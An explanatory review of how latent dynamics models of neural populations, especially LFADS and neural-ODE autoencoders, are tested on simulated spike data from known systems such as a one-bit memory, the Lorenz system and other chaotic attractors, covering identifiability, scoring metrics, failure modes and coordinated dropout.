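# Testing latent dynamics models on systems whose true dynamics are known

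## How a system with known dynamics tests a model of hidden dynamics

A latent dynamics model is a statistical model that describes the joint activity of many neurons using a few hidden variables and a rule for how those variables change over time. A few variables can plausibly describe a large population because its activity usually varies along far fewer dimensions than it has neurons. Neuroscientists fit these models to spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send one another, which electrodes can now record from hundreds or thousands of cells at once. They hope to learn from the fitted rule how the circuit computes, such as how it holds a memory or steers an arm.

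Electrodes don't measure the rule that governs the hidden dynamics. A model can match the recorded spikes closely with a rule quite unlike the brain's, and the recording provides no way to check that rule. Developers therefore test their models on artificial recordings. They choose a system whose equations they know, generate spikes from it, fit the model to the spikes alone, and compare the hidden variables and rule it infers with the true ones.

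### The parts of the system

Kong, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics*, a survey of the field, give a general form that covers most models of this kind. Without its noise term and its optional dependence on past spikes, and with Poisson spike counts, it reads:

zₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ, uₜ)

nₜ = g(zₜ)

yₜ ~ Poisson(nₜ)

Here t counts short time bins, typically a few milliseconds long. The latent state z is a list of D numbers, where D is small. The dynamics f turn the current state and any external input u into the next state. An external input is a signal from outside the modelled system, such as a touch on the skin or activity from another brain area. The readout g turns the D numbers into N firing rates, one per neuron, and each neuron's spike count y is a random draw whose average is that neuron's firing rate. Some authors write the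 dynamics in continuous time, dz/dt = f(z, u), so f gives the speed and direction of change instead of the next state. A hat marks a fitted model's estimate, so ẑ is the model's estimate of z.

Much of the behavior of f can be understood from its fixed points, the states that do not change under the dynamics. For a given constant input, these are the solutions of f(z) = z in discrete time and of f(z) = 0 in continuous time. In discrete time, if the state is a small displacement δ away from a fixed point, the displacement one step later is approximately Jδ, where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at that point. Along an eigenvector of J (a direction that J stretches or shrinks without turning), each step multiplies the displacement by the eigenvalue λ. If |λ| is below 1 for every eigenvalue, all small displacements die out and the fixed point is stable. If |λ| is above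 1 for some eigenvalue, displacements in that direction grow. A complex eigenvalue means that the state circles the fixed point as it approaches or leaves. In continuous time, displacements decay if the real part of λ is negative and grow if it is positive.

### One bit of memory

*Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of simulated datasets, scores and code, explains these ideas with a one-bit memory. The memory receives a series of positive and negative pulses, and its output must keep the sign of the latest one. The computation is this mapping from inputs to outputs, which serves a goal but does not specify how a system would carry it out.

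The dynamics supply the how. A single latent variable is enough, for example with

dz/dt = z − z³ + u.

Without input, this equation has fixed points at −1, 0 and 1. The derivative of the right-hand side, 1 − 3z², is −2 at the outer points and +1 in the middle, so the outer points are stable and the middle one is unstable. A state at −1 stays there indefinitely, which is how the system stores a bit. A positive pulse of u = 1 removes the fixed points at −1 and 0 and leaves a single one near 1.32, and the state rises toward it. If the pulse ends after the state has passed 0, the state settles at 1 and the bit has flipped. A pulse too weak or too short to carry the state past 0 has no lasting effect, and a second positive pulse leaves the bit unchanged.

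Versteeg and colleagues give their memory two neurons whose log firing rates depend linearly on z, a readout they call linear-exponential. For example, if n₁ = exp(z) and n₂ = exp(−z), then when the memory stores 1, the first neuron fires 2.7 spikes per bin on average and the second fires 0.37. When it stores −1, the rates are swapped. The input pulses affect the rates only through z.

A recording measures only neural activity, so the neuroscientist has to infer the dynamics from the activity and the computation from the dynamics. Neither inference is straightforward. Very different dynamics could carry out the same computation. For example, a state that ran forever around one of two separate loops, one for each sign, would store the bit just as well.

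### Generating the spikes and fitting the model

In *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models*, Versteeg, Sedler and Pandarinath (2022) simulated neural spiking from a chaotic system of 3 or 10 variables. They ran the system for a long time and multiplied its trajectory by a matrix of random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, which produced one signal for each of 10 or 100 neurons. They rescaled every signal to mean zero and variance one, took its exponential to obtain a positive firing rate, and drew Poisson spike counts from the rates. They then cut the result into 1,600 segments of 70 bins, trained on 1,280 and kept 320 for evaluation.

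Other groups simulate the neurons differently. Versteeg, Sedler and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts*, gave each of 12 neurons its own S-shaped response curve, ranging from nearly straight to nearly a step. The simulated example in *Computation-Aware Kalman Filtering with Model Selection for Neural Dynamics* (2026) uses a softplus readout, which stays near zero for low inputs and approaches a straight line for high ones, and allows at most one spike per bin. In the Toolkit paper, Versteeg and colleagues warn that such choices can dramatically change which models best capture the true dynamics, so a ranking from one simulation is weak evidence about a brain area with other properties.

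Many of the models under test are sequential autoencoders, networks that compress a whole sequence of spike counts into a starting state and regenerate the sequence from it. In the 2022 version, an encoder reads the spikes of one segment forwards and backwards and outputs the starting state ẑ₀. The model's dynamics then generate ẑ₁, ẑ₂ and so on from ẑ₀ without further spike input, and a readout converts each state into rates. Training adjusts the encoder, dynamics and readout together to make the observed counts as probable as possible under the inferred rates. LFADS, a prominent model of this family, adds a component that infers external inputs. Some tests give the model the true inputs instead, which makes the problem much easier.

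The dynamics inside the autoencoder are a network too. One common choice is the gated recurrent unit, or GRU. It computes the next state as a weighted average of the old state and a candidate state,

ẑₜ = s · ẑₜ₋₁ + (1 − s) · c,

where the weights s and the candidate c both come from simple one-layer functions of ẑₜ₋₁. Every one of those functions maps D numbers to D numbers, so the only way to give a GRU more capacity is to give it more state variables. A neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE, or NODE) removes that restriction: a separate network of any size computes the rate of change of the state, and the model adds the change to the old state. With three state variables and no inputs, a GRU has 36 adjustable numbers in its dynamics. The neural ODE that Versteeg and colleagues used in 2022, with 128 hidden units, has 899.

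### Why the data never fix one latent system

Scoring ẑ against z requires deciding which differences count as errors. Differences that do not change the data cannot count.

Let φ be any invertible function of the latent state, and write w = φ(z) for the state in new coordinates. Define new dynamics F = φ∘f∘φ⁻¹ and a new readout G = g∘φ⁻¹, where ∘ means "apply the right-hand function first". Then

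wₜ₊₁ = φ(zₜ₊₁) = φ(f(zₜ)) = φ(f(φ⁻¹(wₜ))) = F(wₜ)

G(wₜ) = g(φ⁻¹(wₜ)) = g(zₜ) = nₜ.

Two steps of F give φ∘f∘φ⁻¹∘φ∘f∘φ⁻¹. The φ⁻¹∘φ in the middle cancels, which leaves φ∘f∘f∘φ⁻¹, and the same cancellation works for any number of steps. *Analyzing Populations of Neural Networks via Dynamical Model Embedding* (2023) uses this to extend the relation from single steps to entire trajectories. So the system (F, G) started at φ(z₀) has the same firing rates at every moment as (f, g) started at z₀. Spike counts depend on the latent state only through the rates, so every possible recording has the same probability under both systems, and neither more data nor a better algorithm can distinguish them. The argument also holds with external inputs, since F(w, u) = φ(f(φ⁻¹(w), u)) takes the same u as f.

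In the linear case, φ is an invertible matrix U. Substituting z = Uw changes the dynamics matrix A to U⁻¹AU and the readout matrix C to CU, as an appendix to *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS)* (2022) notes. This ambiguity is a problem only for the observer. According to *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025), the lack of a unique set of latent variables does not reduce a network's computing power.

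Two systems are topologically conjugate if a φ of this kind connects them and is continuous in both directions. *Invariant Measures in Time-Delay Coordinates for Unique Dynamical System Identification* (2024) proves that, under mild assumptions, the long-run statistics of several different measurements can identify a single system from a family of conjugate ones. This result does not carry over to latent dynamics models, though it may seem to, because the proof compares the candidate systems through the same measuring functions. A latent dynamics model has to learn its readout along with its dynamics, and the readout can always be adjusted to compensate for φ.

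A change of coordinates preserves much of a system's dynamics. Putting w = 2z + 3 in the one-bit memory moves the fixed points from −1, 0 and 1 to 1, 3 and 5, but the outer two are still stable, and the derivative is still −2 at the outer points and +1 at the middle one. For any smooth φ with a smooth inverse, the Jacobian of F at a fixed point is HJH⁻¹, where H is the Jacobian of φ, and this matrix has the same eigenvalues as J. *Theory IIIb* (2018) gives the same relation for continuous time, along with a weaker one: if φ is merely continuous, only the signs of the eigenvalues have to agree, so stability is preserved but the speed of decay may change. A model that puts the memory's fixed points at 1, 3 and 5 is therefore not wrong to do so, but a model with two fixed points, or with a stable one in the middle, is wrong.

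Researchers align the inferred state with the true one before comparing them. A high score is stronger evidence that the model recovered the true state when the alignment can adjust less. *Identifying Latent Neural Dynamics with Recognition-Parametrised Gaussian Process Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses a linear map, fitted by least squares on the training data, in a test on a simulated oscillator. Stronger assumptions justify a stricter alignment. The model in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) leaves only the order, scale and offset of the latent variables undetermined, so its evaluation adjusts only those.

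### Scores for firing rates and latent states

Rate R² measures how well the inferred rates match the true ones. For a single neuron, R² is 1 minus the squared error divided by the variance of the true rate. The Toolkit averages over neurons and weights each by its variance:

Rate R² = Σᵢ Var(nᵢ) · R²(nᵢ, n̂ᵢ) / Σᵢ Var(nᵢ)

The weighting keeps neurons that barely respond during the task from dragging the score down. (The papers of 2022 and 2023 took the plain average, so their values and the Toolkit's are not strictly comparable.)

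Real recordings come without true rates, and there researchers use co-smoothing. They withhold some neurons entirely, let the model infer the latent state from the rest, and check how well it predicts the spikes of the withheld ones. Pei, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Latents Benchmark '21*, made this the main score of a public comparison on monkey recordings. In bits per spike, the score is

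co-BPS = [L(n̂; y) − L(n̄; y)] / (S · ln 2).

Here y holds the spike counts of the withheld neurons and S is their total. L is the Poisson log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of each count given the predicted rate, summed over neurons and time bins. n̄ is a flat prediction that uses each neuron's mean rate in every bin, and ln 2 converts the result to bits. Suppose a neuron is silent in half of the bins and has a rate of 2 in the other half. A model that predicts these rates exactly gains an average of ln 2 per bin over the flat prediction, and the neuron fires an average of one spike per bin, so the score is 1 bit per spike. A score of zero means that the model does no better than the flat prediction. The 2025 version of the Toolkit paper describes L as the negative log-likelihood, which would reverse the sign, but the 2026 version describes it correctly.

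Rate R² and co-smoothing both disregard anything in the latent state that never reaches the rates. To catch such surplus activity, Versteeg and colleagues introduced State R² in 2022. An affine map (a matrix A plus a constant b) predicts the inferred state from the true one, and the score is the share of the inferred variance that the prediction explains:

State R² = Σᵢ Var(ẑᵢ) · R²(ẑᵢ, (Az + b)ᵢ) / Σᵢ Var(ẑᵢ)

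Suppose the true system has one latent variable, z, with variance 1, and the fitted model has two. The first inferred variable is 2z, which has variance 4 and is fully explained by z. The second has variance 1, is unrelated to z, and has no effect on the predicted rates. If the readout is otherwise correct, Rate R² is 1, but State R² is (4 · 1 + 1 · 0) / (4 + 1) = 0.8. One fifth of the inferred latent variance is unrelated to the true system, and this would not affect any score based on spikes or rates.

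The example also shows how much State R² depends on the scale of the fictitious variable. State R² rises to 0.998 if the variable's variance is reduced to 0.01 and falls to 0.2 if the variance is increased to 16, even though the predicted rates are perfect in every case. A model with a high State R² can therefore still contain a fictitious variable of small amplitude, and that variable may affect the dynamics.

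State R² can also be high when the model has missed part of the true state. If the true state has two independent variables and the model has recovered only one of them, the true state still predicts the model's state perfectly, and State R² = 1. For this reason, Versteeg and colleagues argued in 2023 that State R² means little without good reconstruction. If the recovered variable accounts for half of the variance of every firing rate, Rate R² cannot exceed 0.5, which reveals the omission. Another remedy is to reverse the regression. In *Dynamical modeling of nonlinear latent factors in multiscale neural activity* (2025), a linear map predicts the true latent variables from the inferred ones, so a missing variable lowers the score directly. However, the model with the fictitious variable would get a perfect score on this test.

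State R² can also be low when nothing is wrong with the model. It permits only affine maps, whereas the argument from φ holds for any invertible function. Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2025), in *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, concede that a nonlinear mapping between two topologically identical systems can be mistaken for features the model invented. The effect can be large. Suppose z follows a standard normal distribution over the evaluation data, and a model has ẑ = exp(z), with dynamics and readout changed to match. No data could distinguish this model from the true system, but its State R² is 1/(e − 1), or about 0.58.

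This ambiguity cannot arise if the true and fitted readouts are both linear in the log-rates and every fitted latent dimension affects the rates. Then log n = Cz + d = Ĉẑ + d̂, and solving for ẑ gives an affine function of z. All the datasets in the Toolkit paper have such a readout, but the ambiguity returns if the model fitted to them uses a more flexible one.

Whether a nonlinear distortion is harmless depends on the claim being made. It preserves the number of fixed points and their stability but changes distances and angles. In the Toolkit paper, Versteeg and colleagues caution that the geometry of activity can reflect different solutions to the same task. They provide both linear and nonlinear scores and leave the choice to the user.

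These scores all compare activity, so none of them evaluates f. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) shows that a model can recover a hidden state accurately and still learn its dynamics poorly. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations describe how a nerve cell produces a spike, and one of their hidden variables, m, tracks how far certain sodium channels have opened. In one experiment, a decoder recovered m with an R² above 0.99, but the learned rates of change agreed poorly with the equations on the same data. This is partly because m obeys dm/dt = (m∞ − m)/τ, which divides any error in m by τ. When the time constant τ is short, a tiny error in the state becomes a large error in the dynamics. A stricter test of f is to give the model only a starting state, run its dynamics without further data, and check whether the trajectory stays close to the true one. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear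 Interventional State Space Models* includes this test.

### Three failures that coordinates do not excuse

Versteeg and colleagues name three ways a fitted model can differ from the true system by more than a choice of coordinates. All three are easy to picture in the one-bit memory.

A model underfits when it fails to capture something the true system has. A model of the memory might follow the flip from low to high but miss the flip back. More capacity or training sometimes fixes this, but sometimes no setting of the model's parameters can capture the missing feature, a case the Toolkit paper calls structural underfitting. The linear dynamics dz/dt = az + u, for instance, cannot reproduce the memory, because they have only one fixed point unless a = 0, and with a = 0 the state adds up all past pulses instead of keeping the sign of the last. Underfitting usually lowers Rate R² and co-smoothing,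 so a neuroscientist with real data is more likely to notice it than the other failures.

Invented features are latent activity or dynamics that the true system lacks. For example, the model of the memory might reproduce z perfectly but also carry a second variable, so that after the bit switches on and off again, the state settles at a different fixed point from the one where it began. The true system has no such extra fixed point, and no invertible φ can remove it. Invented features can even improve reconstruction on held-out trials, so choosing the model with the best reconstruction is risky. State R² is the main check when the true system is known. Otherwise, cycle-consistency gives an indirect indication by testing whether the latent state can be recovered from the model's own predicted rates.

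Dynamical misattribution is the crediting of inputs with activity that internal dynamics produced, or the reverse. It arises when the model has to infer the inputs, and a line of algebra shows why it is so hard to exclude. Choose any function h whatever as the model's internal dynamics, let the inferred input simply add to it, and set

ûₜ = zₜ₊₁ − h(zₜ).

The model's next state is then h(zₜ) + ûₜ = zₜ₊₁, which is the true next state. If h = 0, the model's dynamics store nothing, so the inferred input, which should be a brief pulse, stays on for as long as the bit is stored and holds the state in place. The latent trajectory is still correct at every step, and Rate R² and State R² both equal 1. Only comparing the inferred inputs with the true ones, as a score called Input R² does, or inspecting the dynamics would reveal that the two stable states are missing.

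## LFADS and its first tests on simulated activity

LFADS, short for latent factor analysis via dynamical systems, infers external inputs and internal dynamics together from spikes alone. Sussillo, Abbott and colleagues (2016), in *LFADS*, reasoned that if a powerful nonlinear system cannot generate the data by itself, something outside it must have intervened. This idea alone does not rule out dynamical misattribution, since freely chosen inputs can account for any trajectory, so LFADS also penalizes the inputs it infers.

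### The parts of the model

The generator is a GRU that runs the inferred dynamics. Two further steps turn its state into firing rates:

ẑₜ = GRU(ẑₜ₋₁, ûₜ)

vₜ = Bẑₜ + b

n̂ₜ = exp(Cvₜ + c)

The vector v holds the factors, a few signals from which the model computes each neuron's rate. Training sets the matrices B and C and the offsets b and c. Together, the last two lines form a readout that is linear in the log-rates.

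The number of factors limits the dimensionality of the log-rates but not that of the generator, which usually has many more units than there are factors. For example, *Cell-type-specific population dynamics of diverse reward computations*, a study of recordings from mice, uses 256 generator units and 32 factors. At any moment, at least 224 dimensions of that generator's state have no effect on the current rates, although they can affect later rates through the dynamics. These dimensions could contain features that the true system lacks.

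The encoder, which sets the starting state, consists of a forward and a backward GRU. Their final states determine the mean and variance of a Gaussian for each component of ẑ₀, and LFADS samples ẑ₀ from these Gaussians. Without inferred inputs, this one sample has to account for everything that distinguishes the trial from others, except the randomness of the spikes.

The controller, itself a GRU, infers the inputs. A second pair of GRUs reads the trial in both directions, but this time the model keeps their states at every time bin. The controller receives these states and the generator's factors from the previous bin, and outputs a mean and a variance for ûₜ. It needs the factors because a correction depends on what the generator is already producing. *BRAID* (2025) explains that the controller lets the generator take corrections from the data throughout the trial. A good fit with a controller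 is therefore weaker evidence about the dynamics than a good fit from a starting state alone.

One of the GRUs processes the spikes in reverse order, so the input inferred for one moment can depend on later spikes and may even precede the event that caused it. The mouse study processed spikes only in forward order to make its inferred inputs easier to interpret.

### What the penalties control

Training maximizes

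L = Σₜ ln Poisson(yₜ | n̂ₜ) − KL(Q(ẑ₀) ‖ P(ẑ₀)) − Σₜ KL(Q(ûₜ) ‖ P(ûₜ)),

averaged over random draws of the starting state and inputs. The first term is the log-probability of the observed spike counts given the inferred rates. Q is the Gaussian that the encoder or controller produces for a particular trial, and P is the prior, a Gaussian that does not depend on the trial. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two are identical and grows as they differ. L is a lower bound on the log-probability of the data, so raising it is a tractable substitute for maximizing that probability directly.

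Sussillo and colleagues gave the priors a mean of zero and a variance of 0.1. For a single component with mean μ and variance σ², the penalty is then

KL = ½ [(μ² + σ²)/0.1 − 1 − ln(σ²/0.1)].

An input with μ = 0 and σ² = 0.1 has zero penalty and is pure noise, carrying no information about the trial. If the variance stays at 0.1, the formula reduces to 5μ², so an input with a mean of 0.5 has a penalty of 1.25 nats (units of natural logarithm). Including it improves the objective only if it raises the log-probability of the spikes by more than that. A hundred inputs with a mean of 0.05 each also have a total penalty of 1.25 nats. The penalty therefore limits how much information enters the generator, but does not favor brief pulses over a weak input that lasts the whole trial.

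The penalty on ẑ₀ limits how much detail about each trial the starting state can carry. If the penalty is too weak, the starting state can encode random variation in the spiking, and if it is too strong, all trials start from nearly the same state. Sussillo and colleagues increased the penalties gradually because applying them at full strength from the beginning could drive the divergence to zero before the model had learned to use its starting states and inputs.

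They also added an L2 penalty on the squared size of the generator's recurrent weights, which favors simple dynamics. Raising this penalty shifts the explanation of the data from the dynamics to the inputs, while raising the input penalty does the reverse. Sussillo and colleagues acknowledged that separating dynamics from inputs is an ill-posed problem and suggested that the penalties could set the balance between them. The division in a fitted LFADS model therefore partly reflects the modeler's settings. A later test on a three-bit memory varies these settings systematically.

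Later versions changed the prior on the inputs. *BrainWideBench* (2026), a comparison of models on recordings from many brain regions, uses an autoregressive prior, under which each input resembles the one before, to keep inferred inputs smooth over time. The inputs may not be smooth if training also adjusts the prior. When LFADS's developers introduced this kind of prior in 2018, nearly all the learned priors ended up as uncorrelated noise.

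### Spikes from the Lorenz system

Sussillo and colleagues first tested LFADS on the Lorenz system, three equations with chaotic solutions:

dz₁/dt = 10(z₂ − z₁)

dz₂/dt = z₁(28 − z₃) − z₂

dz₃/dt = z₁z₂ − (8/3)z₃

In the Lorenz system, the state circles one of two lobes for a while, then crosses to the other, and a tiny change in the starting state eventually leads to a different sequence of crossings. Sussillo and colleagues ran the system for one second from each of 65 random starting states. They converted its three variables into firing rates for 30 neurons by applying random weights and then an exponential, with a baseline of 5 spikes per second. For each starting state, they drew 20 sets of spikes, using 16 for training and 4 for evaluation. They made the task harder than an earlier Lorenz test, which had 50 neurons, a baseline of 15 spikes per second and dynamics a quarter as fast.

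This system has no input, so LFADS ran without its controller. The comparison methods were GPFA, which smooths activity with Gaussian processes; vLGP, another Gaussian-process method; and PfLDS, which combines linear dynamics with a nonlinear readout. A linear map aligned each model's latent variables with the true ones, and the score was the share of variance in each true variable that the aligned estimate explained.

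| Model | R² for z₁ | R² for z₂ | R² for z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFADS | 0.826 | 0.900 | 0.821 |
| PfLDS | 0.784 | 0.732 | 0.368 |
| GPFA | 0.713 | 0.725 | 0.325 |
| vLGP | 0.477 | 0.377 | 0.015 |

LFADS estimated all three variables more accurately than the other methods did, with by far the largest margin on z₃. None of the other methods modeled nonlinear dynamics of the kind that produced the data, so the result is good evidence that modeling such dynamics helps to infer a hidden state from sparse spikes.

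The regression result is much weaker evidence that the generator had learned the Lorenz equations. The regression predicts the true variables from the inferred ones, the reverse of State R², so extra latent activity doesn't lower the score. The data split also made the test easier than it looks. All 20 trials from one starting state share a trajectory, so every trajectory in the evaluation set had already appeared in training with different spikes. A generator could therefore have scored well by reproducing 65 one-second trajectories without learning the equations that produce them.

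The Lorenz system has three unstable fixed points, one at the origin and the others near (8.49, 8.49, 27) and (−8.49, −8.49, 27). These could have been compared directly with the fixed points of the trained generator. Sussillo and colleagues noted that existing techniques could analyze the generator, but they did not report its fixed points or compare its rule of change with the true one. The mouse study later searched trained generators for fixed points, but it used real recordings, so there were no true fixed points to compare them with.

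### A chaotic network that receives pulses

For the second system, Sussillo and colleagues used a network of 50 artificial neurons with random connections:

τ dz/dt = −z + γW tanh(z) + Bᵤu

W holds the connection weights, Bᵤ distributes the input over the neurons, and τ is 25 milliseconds. The factor γ scales the connections, and the activity is strongly chaotic when γ is 2.5. Shifting and scaling tanh(z) gave firing rates between 0 and 30 spikes per second.

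In the version without input, the dataset had 400 starting states with ten one-second trials each. Twenty dimensions captured over 95% of the variance in the rates, so every model used 20 latent dimensions. Here the score compared inferred rates with true rates, and LFADS beat GPFA and PfLDS on every neuron.

The next version tested the controller by giving the network a brief pulse at a random time between 0.25 and 0.75 seconds in each trial. LFADS had one inferred input and an L2 penalty on its generator. Sussillo and colleagues averaged the inferred input over 512 runs of the model per trial and compared the time of its peak with the true time of the pulse. The two times were close in the great majority of trials, both at γ = 2.5 and in a less chaotic network with γ = 1.5.

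At γ = 2.5, LFADS also used its inferred input to help produce activity that came from the network's internal dynamics, an error called dynamical misattribution. In one example trial, the inferred input marks the pulse correctly but departs from zero at times when no input arrived. Sussillo and colleagues reported this problem and added that stronger chaos also reduces the effect of the pulse, which makes the true input harder to find.

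Sussillo and colleagues then fitted LFADS with an inferred input to networks that received no pulses. The model still inferred an input, with an average strength similar to that inferred in the pulsed networks at times away from the pulse. The inferred input was stronger around real pulses, so a peak well above this background is reasonable evidence of an input, but a modest inferred input may not correspond to anything outside the system. They advised caution and considered the inferred inputs useful even if they are only qualitatively correct.

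Neither test of the network scored the generator's own dynamics, which can be wrong even if the rates and the peak are right.

### Good validation scores from copied spikes

An inferred input can also carry noise. Sussillo and colleagues had described spiky rates that fail to generalize to held-out data as a clear sign of overfitting. Keshtkaran and Pandarinath (2019), in *Enabling hyperparameter optimization in sequential autoencoders for spiking neural data*, found that testing on held-out trials can fail to detect overfitting at all.

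They used the same kind of chaotic network with γ = 2.5, but drove it with two random inputs that changed at every moment. The data were 4,000 one-second trials in 10-millisecond bins, with 800 trials used for validation. They trained 200 LFADS models with the same architecture but random values for five settings: the weights of the two Kullback–Leibler penalties, the L2 penalties on the generator and controller, and the dropout rate. Dropout randomly silences parts of a network during training.

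Some models were too constrained and inferred rates that were too smooth, so they scored badly on both reconstruction and Rate R². Others reconstructed the spikes of held-out trials extremely well but inferred very poor rates. These models had learned to pass spike times from the encoder to the output through the inferred input, with hardly any use of dynamics. Testing on held-out trials doesn't reveal this problem, because the encoder still receives their spikes as input.

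A model can get a better reconstruction score by copying the observed spikes than by inferring the true firing rate. Suppose a neuron fires at a steady 15 spikes per second, or 0.15 per bin. A model that infers exactly this rate gets an average log-likelihood of about −0.44 per bin. A model that sets the "rate" in each bin to the observed count gets about −0.14, and does equally well on new trials, even though its rates consist entirely of noise. If the input penalty is light enough, training will lead to this kind of copying.

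The obvious defense against copying is to limit the inferred input to few dimensions, and in 2018 the developers of LFADS recommended using as few as possible. Keshtkaran and Pandarinath objected that the right number may differ between datasets, for example between brain areas, and that the risk of copying may vary with the amount of data, the number of neurons and the complexity of the dynamics. A researcher therefore doesn't know in advance how tightly to constrain the model. Keshtkaran and Pandarinath wanted to try models with ample capacity while still detecting or preventing copying.

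### Sample validation and coordinated dropout

Sample validation detects copying by withholding individual spike counts instead of whole trials. Keshtkaran and Pandarinath randomly chose 20% of the entries in the table of neurons, time bins and trials, replaced them with zeros at the model's input, and scaled up the others to compensate. They also excluded the withheld entries from training. The model still infers a rate for every withheld entry, so its error on those entries measures how well it predicts counts it could not have copied. Across 200 new models, lower error on withheld entries generally went with a higher Rate R², though the relation was weaker among the best models.

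Coordinated dropout prevents the model from copying its input. At each training step, a new random mask selects the entries that the encoder receives, and only the remaining entries count toward the reconstruction error, so no entry helps to predict itself. Because spiking noise is independent across entries, the model can reduce its error only by finding structure that the entries share.

Keshtkaran and Pandarinath demonstrated the effect on a linear autoencoder, which predicts each signal as a weighted sum of all signals. Let mⱼ be 1 if the mask shows signal j to the model and 0 if it hides it. The prediction is

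ŷᵢ = Σⱼ Uᵢⱼmⱼyⱼ,

and the error for signal i counts only if mᵢ = 0. The gradient that would train Uᵢᵢ, the weight with which a signal copies itself, therefore contains the factor mᵢ(1 − mᵢ), which is always zero. In their example, five hidden factors produced 40 noisy signals. Without the mask, U became the identity matrix, a perfect copy. With the mask, the error against the noisy signals rose, but the error against the underlying noise-free signals fell dramatically.

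With coordinated dropout, Keshtkaran and Pandarinath showed the LFADS encoder 70% of the entries at each training step and scored the model on the other 30%. The ordinary validation score then tracked Rate R² closely, more so than sample validation did. But because coordinated dropout withholds information from the encoder at each step, the model may underfit if the recording has few neurons compared with the number of latent dimensions. Keshtkaran and Pandarinath still considered sample validation useful in such cases.

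Coordinated dropout addresses copied noise, and the evidence for it comes from firing rates. It does not determine whether a shared signal came from dynamics or from inputs. In the one-bit memory, a false input that holds the state in place follows from activity common to both neurons. A model can therefore infer this input from the entries it receives, and coordinated dropout does not train the model to remove it.

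### AutoLFADS

Once they had a reliable validation score, Keshtkaran and Pandarinath automated the choice of settings. They used population-based training to train a few tens of LFADS models in parallel while adjusting the learning rate, the share of entries shown to the encoder, and the penalties. Researchers now call this approach AutoLFADS. *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* describes how the algorithm ranks the models by validation score at regular intervals and replaces the poor ones with slightly altered copies of the best.

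Keshtkaran and Pandarinath tested automatic tuning of LFADS on recordings from the motor cortex of a monkey reaching for targets. With all 2,296 trials, the automatically tuned models decoded the speed and direction of the monkey's hand about as well as models with manually chosen settings. With a tenth of the trials, the automatically tuned models still performed well, while the manually tuned ones deteriorated significantly.

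For the hand-set comparison model, they switched to settings with inferred inputs after settings without them had collapsed on small datasets. They suspected that models without inputs are harder to train because the error signal must travel back through the entire generator and encoder, while inputs provide a shorter path. A researcher may thus include inferred inputs to make training work, whether or not the brain area received any.

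*BrainWideBench* follows AutoLFADS and tunes the penalties and both kinds of dropout separately for each recording session and task. For co-smoothing, it also hides whole neurons during training because the test withholds them too. In *lfads-torch*, Sedler and Pandarinath (2023) collected the existing variants of LFADS in one open-source implementation. The basic model has changed little. *Improved interpretability in LFADS models using a learned, context-dependent per-trial bias* starts from essentially the 2016 equations and adds an offset for each trial.

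### Lorenz data in 2025 and 2026

The Lorenz test has also remained in use. *Computation-Aware Kalman Filtering with Model Selection for Neural Dynamics* describes spikes from a Lorenz system as a standard benchmark and uses the same three parameters as Sussillo and colleagues. The paper's score compares predicted firing rates with true ones, so it does not directly evaluate the learned rule.

Other recent papers use different measures. *Energy-based Autoregressive Generation for Neural Population Dynamics* (2025) introduces a model that generates artificial neural activity, and compares the generated rates, spikes and correlations between neurons with the real ones. Close agreement shows that the model reproduces the population's statistics, but many different dynamics could produce the same statistics. *A Factorized Low-Rank RNN Framework for Uncovering Independent Neural Latent Dynamics*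 (2025) combines the Lorenz system with the Thomas system, which is also chaotic, and tests whether a model can separate them. It reports R² for the latent variables after alignment and a measure of dependence between the two groups of variables. The dependence was about 0.13 for its model, close to the 0.1 for the true variables, and 0.86 for a similar network without the separation.

Later tests changed the simulated data somewhat. *Dynamical modeling of nonlinear latent factors in multiscale neural activity* adds random noise to the Lorenz equations and simulates 750 trials of 200 steps. Before each trial, the system runs for 500 steps from a random point. Each trial therefore has its own trajectory, which removes the overlap between training and evaluation data that made the 2016 test easier. *Improved inference of latent neural states from calcium imaging data* adapts LFADS to recordings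 of fluorescence, a slow, indirect measure of spiking, and again starts from a simulated Lorenz system.

*Identifying Latent Neural Dynamics with Recognition-Parametrised Gaussian Process Dynamical Systems* tests the dynamics themselves on a simpler system, the Van der Pol oscillator. This system has two variables and one fixed point, an unstable spiral from which the state winds outward onto a loop. After training on 50 trials of simulated spikes, the model recovered the flow around the loop and a fixed point consistent with that spiral. Its largest advantage over SING, a competing method, was in predicting the dynamics. Comparing only firing rates could have hidden this difference.

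## Recovering chaotic attractors with two kinds of model

The early LFADS tests did not show whether a generator that produces the right firing rates also has the right dynamics. In 2022, Versteeg and colleagues tested this for two kinds of sequential autoencoder, one that models the dynamics with a GRU and one that uses a neural ODE. They scored the trained models with State R² and compared their fixed points with those of the true systems. The neural ODE did much better on both measures. It still made errors, some of which come from the data and would affect any equally flexible model.

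### Five chaotic systems

Two copies of a chaotic system that start in almost the same state drift apart exponentially, but both stay within a bounded region. The set of states they settle onto is the system's attractor. Versteeg and colleagues simulated five chaotic systems with software from Gilpin's *Chaos as an interpretable benchmark for forecasting and data-driven modelling* (2021), which presents a collection of 131 such systems. Gilpin assembled the collection partly because earlier studies had relied heavily on single examples such as the Lorenz system.

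| System | True dimensions | Simulated neurons | Time bins per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arneodo | 3 | 10, and 100 in a second dataset | 35 |
| Rössler | 3 | 10 | 35 |
| Lorenz | 3 | 10 | 70 |
| Mackey-Glass | 10 | 100 | 35 |
| Mac Arthur | 10 | 100 | 70 |

Most of the detailed results concern the Arneodo system, which derives from a model of interacting species:

dz₁/dt = z₂

dz₂/dt = z₃

dz₃/dt = 5.5z₁ − 4.5z₂ − z₃ − z₁³

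Versteeg and colleagues chose it because its chaos is mild and its trajectories pass close to its fixed points, which makes those points easier to identify.

The Mac Arthur system describes five species that compete for five resources. The Mackey-Glass system describes a physiological circuit with delayed feedback, whose rate of change depends on its value two time units earlier. Versteeg and colleagues made it 10-dimensional by combining the present value with nine earlier ones. The full state of a delay equation is its whole recent history, so 10 is a less exact "true" dimension for this system than 3 is for the Lorenz system.

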